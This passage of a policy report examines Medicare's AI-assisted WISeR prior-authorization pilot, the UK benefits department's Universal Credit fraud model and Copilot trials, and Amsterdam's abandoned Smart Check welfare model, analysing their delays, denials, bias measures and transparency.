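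Automatic approval was probably the safest option for patients, since nobody would lose a treatment because of an untested program. But doctors in Ohio would still have to fill in forms for a review that did not take place. It is unclear how long Innovaccer followed this plan. The plan evidently did not guarantee quick approvals, since by March doctors in the state were complaining that they had waited weeks for an answer.

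### Complaints and warning letters

CMS learned of many problems within weeks, partly from doctors. Between January and March it wrote to four of the six vendors. The letters became public on 27 October through the EFF's lawsuit. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes what CMS had found.

| Vendor | State | Date of letter | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
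| Innovaccer | Ohio | 20 February | An online portal due on 5 January, and then on 5 February, still did not work |
| Zyter | Arizona | 27 February | Doctors and patients had received no decision letters |
| Virtix Health | Washington | 17 March | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" |

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others. It said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews, and that it was meeting the deadlines by 28 February. The released records contain no written reply from Innovaccer or Virtix.

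CMS demanded corrective action plans from Innovaccer and Virtix, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if it missed the deadlines. Innovaccer still had not finished building or testing some features, according to an April status report. It is not clear whether CMS withheld any money.

CMS reacted much faster than Michigan's unemployment agency, which made automatic fraud findings for almost two years, but CMS kept its warnings private. The EFF requested the pilot's records and, after CMS did not produce them, sued on 25 March (EFF, *Complaint*, 2026). The EFF published the first large batch of records in September. By then, the Senate had already voted on whether to end the pilot, without having seen the letters or the vendors' figures on denials.

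### Delays and denials

According to EFF, vendors failed to answer a significant number of requests within 72 hours in the first months. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. EFF's article does not give the overall share of late replies.

The most detailed figures on waiting times come from Washington State. In April, the state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange now took four to eight. The University of Washington's medical system said replies to requests took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections.

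These figures come from hospitals that have to do the extra paperwork, and Senator Cantwell, who published them, opposes the pilot. They also cover only one vendor, Virtix, in its first four months. One comparison in her report is doubtful because it gives three days as the standard approval time before WISeR, when most of these treatments needed no approval. Three days is also the limit CMS set for vendors, so the figure is probably a target rather than a measurement. But CMS had sent Virtix its own warning a month earlier, which makes the hospitals' account more credible.

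Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These counts don't measure how often the vendors were wrong. A vendor may deny a request because the treatment is unsuitable or because a document is missing, and one patient can account for several denials if the doctor keeps resubmitting.

Some requests were denied at first and later approved. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, asked for a steroid injection because back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. Virtix denied the request on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he first applied. Edgerly could walk again after the injection. Under the payment formula, Virtix should have earned nothing from that denial, but the formula does not account for the weeks he spent waiting.

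The three-day limit may encourage such denials. The Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026), a background paper from the committee's Democrats, states that vendors often reply on time but with an initial denial, which forces the doctor to start again. If so, figures on how quickly vendors reply will understate how long patients wait.

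### A fall in treatments

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University studied how the pilot affected the number of treatments patients received. They used Epic Cosmos, a large database of electronic health records, to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. They measured how use was changing in both groups in 2024 and 2025, before the pilot, then estimated how many treatments patients in the pilot states would have received in the first half of 2026 if use there had followed the trend elsewhere.

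Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected, and combined use of the other targeted treatments was nearly 20% lower, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months and narrowed in the next three.

Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that the use of treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall, since a general decline in medical care in those states would have reduced other treatments too. He also points out that the data are not restricted to people on Medicare. The effect on patients the pilot covers may therefore be larger than the headline figures. If patients in traditional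 Medicare normally received half of the injections, and nothing changed for other patients, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among those in traditional Medicare.

Suppose that doctors in one area gave 850 injections when they would normally have given 1,000. Some of the other 150 patients may have avoided a procedure that would not have helped them. Others may have needed the injection, but a vendor refused it or their doctor did not think the paperwork was worth the trouble. Some may have had the injection later. The data do not distinguish these cases, and Neprash said that the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary".

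The narrowing gap also has several possible explanations. Delayed patients may have begun to receive treatment, or vendors may have cleared their backlogs. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system. He asks whether the extra work is worthwhile if it results in "relatively little change in who gets care".

Researchers could follow patients whose requests vendors denied and compare their pain, later surgery and opioid use with those of similar patients elsewhere. CMS could also have independent specialists reassess a random sample of requests. Its audits may already do part of this, but EFF's list of the main records that CMS has released includes no audit results.

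### How much of this is the AI's fault?

Many of the complaints would have arisen even if people had done all the reviews. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes the case of Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to a clinic every quarter for a spinal injection. In February the clinic told him that he now needed approval first, so he had to go home and come back about a month later. Any new approval rule creates extra work like this. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) likewise objects to the administrative barriers to care that prior authorization creates, and notes that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' promise to use prior authorization less.

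The late portal in Ohio and the missing letters in Arizona and New Jersey seem to have resulted from a rushed launch. One doctor's office in Ohio had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Even a program that judged every request correctly would not have helped a patient whose doctor never received the answer.

The evidence that the AI made wrong decisions is weaker. Hospitals in Washington reported denials that were inconsistent with clinical criteria and gave no clear reason, and CMS questioned the pattern of denials at Virtix. But a clinician had to review each of those denials. The clinician may have accepted a bad recommendation from the software or misread the rules independently. A vendor may also have been strict because it earns money from denials, an incentive that would exist even if it used no AI.

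An auditor would need to see what the software recommended before the clinician decided, and how often the clinician disagreed, to tell these explanations apart. The EFF requested any tests of the vendors' technology for accuracy, bias or invented information, but none appear in its list of the main released records. Critics therefore cannot show that AI is causing the high number of denials at Virtix, and CMS has published nothing that would rule it out.

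### CMS's case for the pilot

CMS argues that unnecessary treatment is expensive and can hurt people. It cites an estimate that 25% of US health spending is wasteful. Its figure for traditional Medicare is much smaller, at $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion for treatments of little value in 2022, excluding fraud. An unneeded operation exposes a patient to avoidable complications. CMS also cites a study that linked treatment by providers who were later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

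The agency has evidence that prior authorization can reduce spending without obvious harm. When Medicare required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths. Approval rules also helped cut Medicare's half-yearly spending on a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. People in Medicare Advantage, where such rules are common, receive 9.2% fewer low-value treatments than people in traditional Medicare.

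CMS stresses that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. Vendors must apply existing published rules, and doctors submit much the same records as before, only earlier. The agency chose treatments that are mostly elective and tried to exclude those that would be risky to delay. It also considered exempting doctors with at least 90% of their requests approved. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* notes CMS's position that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. Doctors can resubmit requests without limit, patients keep their right to appeal, and CMS can withhold a vendor's payments or remove it from the pilot.

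These safeguards are substantial, and there is a good case for reviewing some of these treatments. But the ambulance results are weak evidence of how reviewers behave when they earn more by denying more, because in Medicare's older approval programs the regional contractors do the reviews and CMS pays their costs. Resubmitting a request also takes time, and many patients in the pilot had little of it.

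Fraud is a stronger argument for reviewing some treatments than others. Federal officials have pointed to fraud involving skin substitutes, but these made up less than 1% of the requests in Washington, according to the Senate Finance Committee paper. Most patients facing delays wanted treatment for chronic pain or incontinence.

### Attempts in Congress to end the pilot

Opponents in Congress tried to stop WISeR before it began. A House committee adopted an amendment against it in September 2025, but the spending law of February 2026 did not include the amendment, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

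In May 2026 GAO gave members of Congress another way to force a vote on WISeR. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then use a special procedure to repeal it. The health department had not sent Congress the notice that created WISeR, arguing that the notice was only guidance, that the department's pilots are voluntary and that Medicare's coverage rules had not changed.

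GAO rejected this defence. It found that the notice had in effect transferred decisions about certain claims from the regional contractors to the vendors, who would use new technology and had a different financial incentive. This could change which claims Medicare paid, even under the same coverage rules, so GAO concluded that the notice was a rule and should have gone to Congress. GAO did not find that vendors had wrongly denied claims, and it said the pilot's practical effects were still unclear. Its decision did not suspend the pilot.

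Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal WISeR eight days later. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), the review act could protect the resolution from a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority of senators block most bills. The resolution would then need only a simple majority in the Senate.

The pilot's opponents won some Republican support in June, when the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred CMS from using federal money to run WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. Olsen (2026), in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, saw this as another sign of lawmakers' concern about delays. Later that month Democrats wrote to CMS to ask for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats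 push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

The Senate then voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up the repeal on 16 July, according to Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The House spending bill also stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left WISeR running.

As of early December 2026, the pilot continues in all six states. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December, so opponents could try to add a ban to the next spending bill. Hanson notes that Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January, but the president could veto a repeal.

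CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and treatments. An internal plan from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists air ambulances, MRI scans and cancer treatment as possible additions. Some of these requests would need an urgent answer, and a wait of several weeks could harm those patients far more than it harms a patient who needs a steroid injection.

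## Britain's AI plan and its benefits department

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 urges the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI, which means testing it on a small scale and then spreading what works. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions to about 23 million people, was already doing this. It has dropped several prototypes but kept a fraud model that it says works less well than it expected.

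### From pilot to scale

The plan's method for the public sector is "scan, pilot, scale". Officials look for tasks that AI could help with, run small trials and extend the successful ones. Each of the government's main policy "missions" would have an AI lead to help find such tasks, according to *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a summary by BCS, the professional body for IT. The justice ministry has since published its own AI plan.

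The plan also urges the government to use its purchasing power to build the British AI industry, which gives officials a reason to buy AI besides improving services. In *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Sanchez-Graells predicted that the plan and tight budgets would put AI adoption "top of the agenda" for public bodies.

Ministers have said that digital technology could raise public sector productivity by £45 billion a year. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed this figure under "hype" in *Rewiring the state* (2026). They warned that such projections lead civil servants to believe the government will reward optimism over honesty. They also criticised the government's digital "roadmap" for having no overall measures of delivery.

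The plan sets no minimum accuracy that a pilot must reach before a department extends it, so departments largely decide for themselves. The science department, which oversees government technology, told MPs it would strengthen its spending controls on high-risk AI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Those controls could stop an expensive project, but they may not affect a tool that a department builds with its own staff and budget.

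Some departments may not know what AI their teams are using. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023. Only 15 of the 32 that had deployed AI said they always or usually identified use cases at organisational level before deployment, according to UK Parliament.

### Trials of office assistants

The largest pilots tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts text and summarises documents. More than 20,000 civil servants used it for three months and saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*.

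The Department for Work and Pensions ran its own trial of Copilot with 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without Copilot, and interviewed staff. According to *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026), users saved an average of 19 minutes a day, and 73% of them reported better work.

The comparison group makes DWP's trial more convincing than a survey of users alone. But staff reported these results themselves, and fewer than half of the participants answered the survey. The 73% figure is weak evidence that Copilot users made fewer mistakes, since the Los Angeles caseworkers were poor judges of their chatbot's accuracy. A tool could also save its user 19 minutes but leave a colleague with half an hour of corrections.

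The Department for Business and Trade was more cautious about its trial of Copilot with 1,000 staff. It found small time savings, mostly in written work, but some other tasks took longer. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the department found no evidence that the savings had improved productivity.

DWP's trial left out jobcentre staff, so its results provide little evidence of how Copilot would affect people on benefits. The government also planned to pilot an AI assistant for job seekers in 2026 with the AI company Anthropic, according to techUK (2026). Time saved is a reasonable first measure for a tool that drafts emails, but it would be a poor one for a tool that advises claimants, so officials would need to check whether the assistant's advice was right.

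### Prototypes that DWP dropped

In January 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system. They included A-cubed, which was meant to help jobcentre staff steer people into work, and Aigent, which was meant to speed up disability payments. Officials had found it hard to make such systems reliable, test them thoroughly and extend them to many users.

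These failures partly show that piloting worked, because DWP stopped before millions of claimants depended on the tools. But the failures became public through freedom of information requests, and when a department does not publish why a prototype failed, others may repeat the mistake. In October 2026 the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* concluded that DWP refines its ideas in trials before scaling them, but should apply good practice more consistently and share what it learns more effectively.

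### The model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) let people apply for advances online, it received about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million.

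DWP began using a statistical model against this fraud in 2021–22. The department describes the model in a public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The model learns from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If the probability is high, an employee reviews the available information and decides whether to pay.

The employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model sent the request. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated as low-risk. This is a sensible defence against automation bias, because staff cannot defer to a score they do not see or assume that every request is suspicious.

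DWP says the model is about three times as effective as a random check. Staff found fraud 2.9 times as often among the requests the model flagged as in a control sample. This ratio does not show what share of flagged requests were fraudulent. If 1% of all requests were fraudulent and the control sample were representative, only 2.9% of flagged requests would be fraudulent.

The precision may be higher than that. DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 and estimates that it lost between nothing and £60 million of this to fraud and error. The top of that range is 7.5% of the money. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of the flags would be right. The precision could be higher still, because the estimate leaves out fraud that staff stopped in time. DWP could settle the question by publishing how many requests the model flags, but it withholds that number.

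Schofield, DWP's most senior official, wrote in a letter to MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). Staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that it flagged. If 22% of flags were right, staff would have had to check about 32,000 requests to find those 7,000, and about 25,000 of the people they checked would have been honest. DWP did not answer when Trendall's colleagues asked whether the model had saved more than it cost.

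In its public record, DWP says the model "contributed to more than halving" the fraud. It may have, but other controls evidently accounted for most of the fall. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because DWP's estimated ranges for fraud in advances overlap, at £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and zero to £60 million for 2024–25. Schofield said that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure this fraud. But DWP already sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests, so it has some of the data it would need.

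### What the fairness tests found

In late 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain DWP's 11-page fairness analysis of the model. DWP had found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but concluded that there were "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The charity complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that DWP had already given a similar assurance in an annual report without publishing the results.

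Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, then found that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". In reply, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*.

It did so in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) examined requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compared how often the model referred people from different groups to staff, and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that staff refused to pay. A ratio of 2 in the table means twice as often as in the comparison group.

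| Group | Comparison group | Referrals | Correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

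These figures describe one statistical model and the department that runs it, not what AI can do in late 2026. The result for people aged 66 and over is rough because they made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for those aged 55–65 is more troubling because the model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35–44, although its referrals of them were correct only slightly more than half as often. DWP accepted that for the older groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

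The nationality result is harder to judge. Referrals of foreign nationals were right about as often as referrals of UK nationals. But because the model flagged foreign nationals 2.27 times as often, it also wrongly flagged them more than twice as often. If fraud is more common in one group, an imperfect model cannot give both groups the same precision, false positive rate and chance of catching fraud. Officials have to choose which of these matters most, as Amsterdam found when it tested a welfare model for bias.

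DWP judged the model's result for couples too generously, counting it as good because both ratios were below 1. The model referred couples almost as often as single people, but those referrals were right only about a quarter as often. A model that targeted fraud well would have referred far fewer couples. The same problem affects people who reported an illness, though less severely.

DWP's tests also covered only age, one of nine characteristics protected by British equality law. The others include race, sex, religion and disability, and reporting an illness is not the same as having a disability in law. DWP asks claimants optional questions about the other characteristics, but will not use the answers unless at least 70% of a group responds, and too few of the people flagged as high-risk did. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have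 built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The 70% rule is reasonable because a small and unrepresentative group of answers could mislead, but as a result nobody knows whether the model wrongly flags some ethnic groups more often.

DWP's method of counting correct referrals has another weakness. If an employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the refusal counts as a success for the model. To detect such errors, DWP could have a second employee decide a sample of the refused requests again without seeing the first decision.

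### Why DWP kept the model

DWP decided it was "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model. It argued that a person makes every decision, that the model finds more fraud than random checks would, and that asking everyone for evidence instead would burden all honest claimants. Flagged requests that staff approved took a median of one day longer than requests that no fraud control had stopped. A refused claimant can appeal or ask for another advance, and the refusal does not automatically end the main claim.

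These are good reasons to have some model. A day's wait is also a much smaller harm than the months of lost income people suffered in Michigan. But a median doesn't show the longest waits, and people who ask for an advance may have no other money for food. The small savings also weaken the case for accepting such large differences between groups. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall's colleagues that they raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

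DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. Trendall reported in April 2026 that an assessment of the model's effectiveness would detail the changes, and DWP sent MPs its *Universal Credit advances model effectiveness assessment* (2026) that July. A good test of the retraining is whether the model's referrals of people aged 55–65 are now correct as often as its referrals of younger people.

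The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also looked into the model. It closed its inquiry in August 2026 after DWP showed it classified information, according to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The IMA was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". A model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often if it uses something that tends to go with nationality, such as a short address history.

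### The transparency standard

Britain's nearest equivalent to the US inventories is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Ministers introduced it in 2021 and made it mandatory across government in 2024, through guidance rather than law. A department fills in a public record for each tool, with fields for its purpose, data, human review, risks and performance.

Departments were slow to comply. In the NAO's 2023 survey, only 8 of the 32 bodies with deployed AI said they always or usually met transparency standards for tools that strongly influence decisions. By March 2025, when the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* came out, departments had published just 33 records, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. The committee asked the science department to report on compliance within six months and to show that its assurance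 of high-risk AI was robust.

The committee also doubted that many departments were ready for AI. In an NAO survey of 87 government bodies, 62% named access to good data as a barrier. About 28% of central government's systems were outdated, and a third of the 72 riskiest still had no money for repairs, according to Futurescot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges*. A model that reads claims from such systems can repeat their errors.

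The science department had agreed in evidence that departments should publish more records, and they have. Trendall reports that there were 125 by April 2026, including 12 from DWP. This is a clear improvement, but a published record may contain little evidence of reliability.

DWP published its record of the advances model in December 2025. It repeated in the performance field that the model is about three times as effective as a control sample and that the typical delay is one day. It gave no precision or false positive rate. It also withheld 17 fields, including how often it uses the model, saying the details could help criminals. That is a fair reason to hide which features of a claim raise the risk score, but a weaker one for hiding the number of people flagged, which would not help a fraudster avoid a flag.

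People who think a department has withheld too much under the transparency standard have no formal way to challenge it, whereas under freedom of information law they could complain to a regulator. Selman warned that departments may end up "marking their own homework".

### Savings targets and the next model

DWP has strong financial reasons to use more models like this. It has promised gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. Much of this should come from Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims that may be wrong. By March 2025 staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. That was 11% more than DWP had expected, but a smaller share of the claims was wrong than it had hoped. It now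 expects the reviews to save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

DWP's overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% of spending to 8.5% in 2025–26, the lowest rate since the benefit became fully available, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The auditors attribute most of the fall to less fraud over earnings, such as self-employed people declaring too little income, and do not mention machine learning. The advances model could not have contributed much to the fall, since it saves less than £2 million a year and DWP overpaid £6.7 billion of Universal Credit.

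The department has also piloted models for other parts of Universal Credit, including self-employment, savings, housing and whether claimants live with a partner, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that internal documents show differences between groups in several pilot tools too. In July 2025 the advances model was still the only machine learning model DWP had deployed at scale.

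In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to an employee for a decision, not to an investigator. But she gave none of the figures he asked for, although DWP had some of them for advances.

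Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Staff would still make every decision. A good model could spare many honest claimants a review and find more errors with the same staff. To show that its model does this, DWP would need to review a random sample of claims alongside the model's choices and publish how many claims in each group were wrong.

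## Amsterdam's abandoned welfare fraud model

Amsterdam found that its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, treated groups unequally, and dropped it after one pilot. Britain's benefits department found similar problems in its own fraud model but kept it. Amsterdam had begun designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project with the city's help and published their findings in June 2025. Smart Check was a small statistical model, so its errors are evidence about the city's methods, not about what AI can do in late 2026.

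### The childcare benefits scandal

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of fraud, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

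Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. With Smart Check, it wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations.

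### What the model learned

Amsterdam caseworkers read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Its investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may stop during an investigation. The fraud model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworkers' first screening.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a statistical model that learns how much each input should raise or lower a score and adds up the effects. Officials can therefore see which facts made an application look risky. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, income, housing, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

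Some of these inputs depend on accurate records. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of an applicant who used to have too much money to qualify for welfare but no longer does. An algorithm that checks assets will assess that person incorrectly if the city has not updated its files.

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether a case would be labelled "investigation-worthy". That label is much vaguer than fraud and can cover a serious mistake on a form. The city admitted that its staff had applied it subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If staff had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model would have learned the same bias, even without data on nationality.

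The training cases were also unrepresentative. More than half carried the label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. A model trained on such cases can easily overestimate how many ordinary applicants need investigating.

### The first bias test

The city first ran Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

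The city tested its caseworkers the same way, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite bias, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

Whether a model is biased can depend on how one counts its errors. Lighthouse calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53% | 35% |
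| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 18% | 14% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 44% | 26% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

The model appeared biased against foreigners on the first three measures but against Dutch citizens on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, and that every group should bear the same share of it. It rejected the last measure as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

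### Why correcting one bias can create another

These measures conflict when the share of applications that need investigating differs between groups. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, of which 400 need investigating in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, a model flags three-quarters of the applications that need investigating, and a quarter of its flags are wrong. The model then wrongly flags twice as many people in group A as in group B. To correct this, the city raises the score at which people in group A are flagged.

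| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B (unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Share of cases needing investigation that the model finds | 75% | 50% | 75% |

The two groups now bear the same burden of wrong flags. But a flag on someone in group B is now more likely to be wrong than a flag on someone in group A, and the model misses half the cases it should find in group A. The city could also have equalised the burden by wrongly flagging another 50 people in group B, which would have helped nobody.

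The formula for precision given earlier shows why no setting of the model satisfies everyone. If *p* is precision, *b* the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

*f* = *c* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If two groups have the same precision and catch rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false accusations. In the example, these rates start at 17% and 6%. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

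The figures for Amsterdam's original model imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating. However, city staff decided who needed investigating, so part of the difference may reflect whom they suspected. No fairness formula can separate that from a real difference in errors between the groups.

### Reweighting the data

The city tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom staff had labelled worth investigating and more weight to those staff had cleared. It did the reverse for Western applicants.

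Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western ones. If each labelled non-Western case counts as 0.875 of a case and each labelled Western case as about 1.17, both groups have a weighted total of 52.5 labelled cases. With matching adjustments to the cleared cases, the data no longer gives the model a basis for treating facts associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of risk in themselves.

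In the city's tests, this made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants whom the model wrongly flagged almost equal, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between how often flags were wrong for Dutch applicants and for foreign applicants grew substantially. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal averages could hide discrimination against smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every combination of characteristics would not fully solve this, because many groups would be too small to give a reliable figure.

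### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. *Researchworthiness* (a machine-translated title), the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse dates it to June through August. When the model flagged an application, one enforcement employee checked whether the case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.

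Smart Check failed on both of the city's main criteria. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men.

The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low. Lighthouse thinks this happened because the model had learned from cases in which more than half of the applicants needed investigating. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. A 22% gap would then mean that 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged, and a fair model would produce a gap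 at least that large in nearly one pilot in five. If the model wrongly flagged 20%, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in 20.

It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse states that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot. The register fits Lighthouse's account better, since it describes employees checking applications after the model had labelled them. If Lighthouse is right, the city was comparing the model with the caseworkers' earlier record, and the 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones.

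A stronger pilot would have had caseworkers and the model screen every application separately. Investigators could then have checked everyone flagged by either, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which people each had flagged. This would have shown how many cases each missed and how many people each wrongly flagged. Even so, the earlier record gave Amsterdam a standard that the model had to beat. Without that standard, officials might have counted every error Smart Check found as a success.

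### Who stopped it, and why they could

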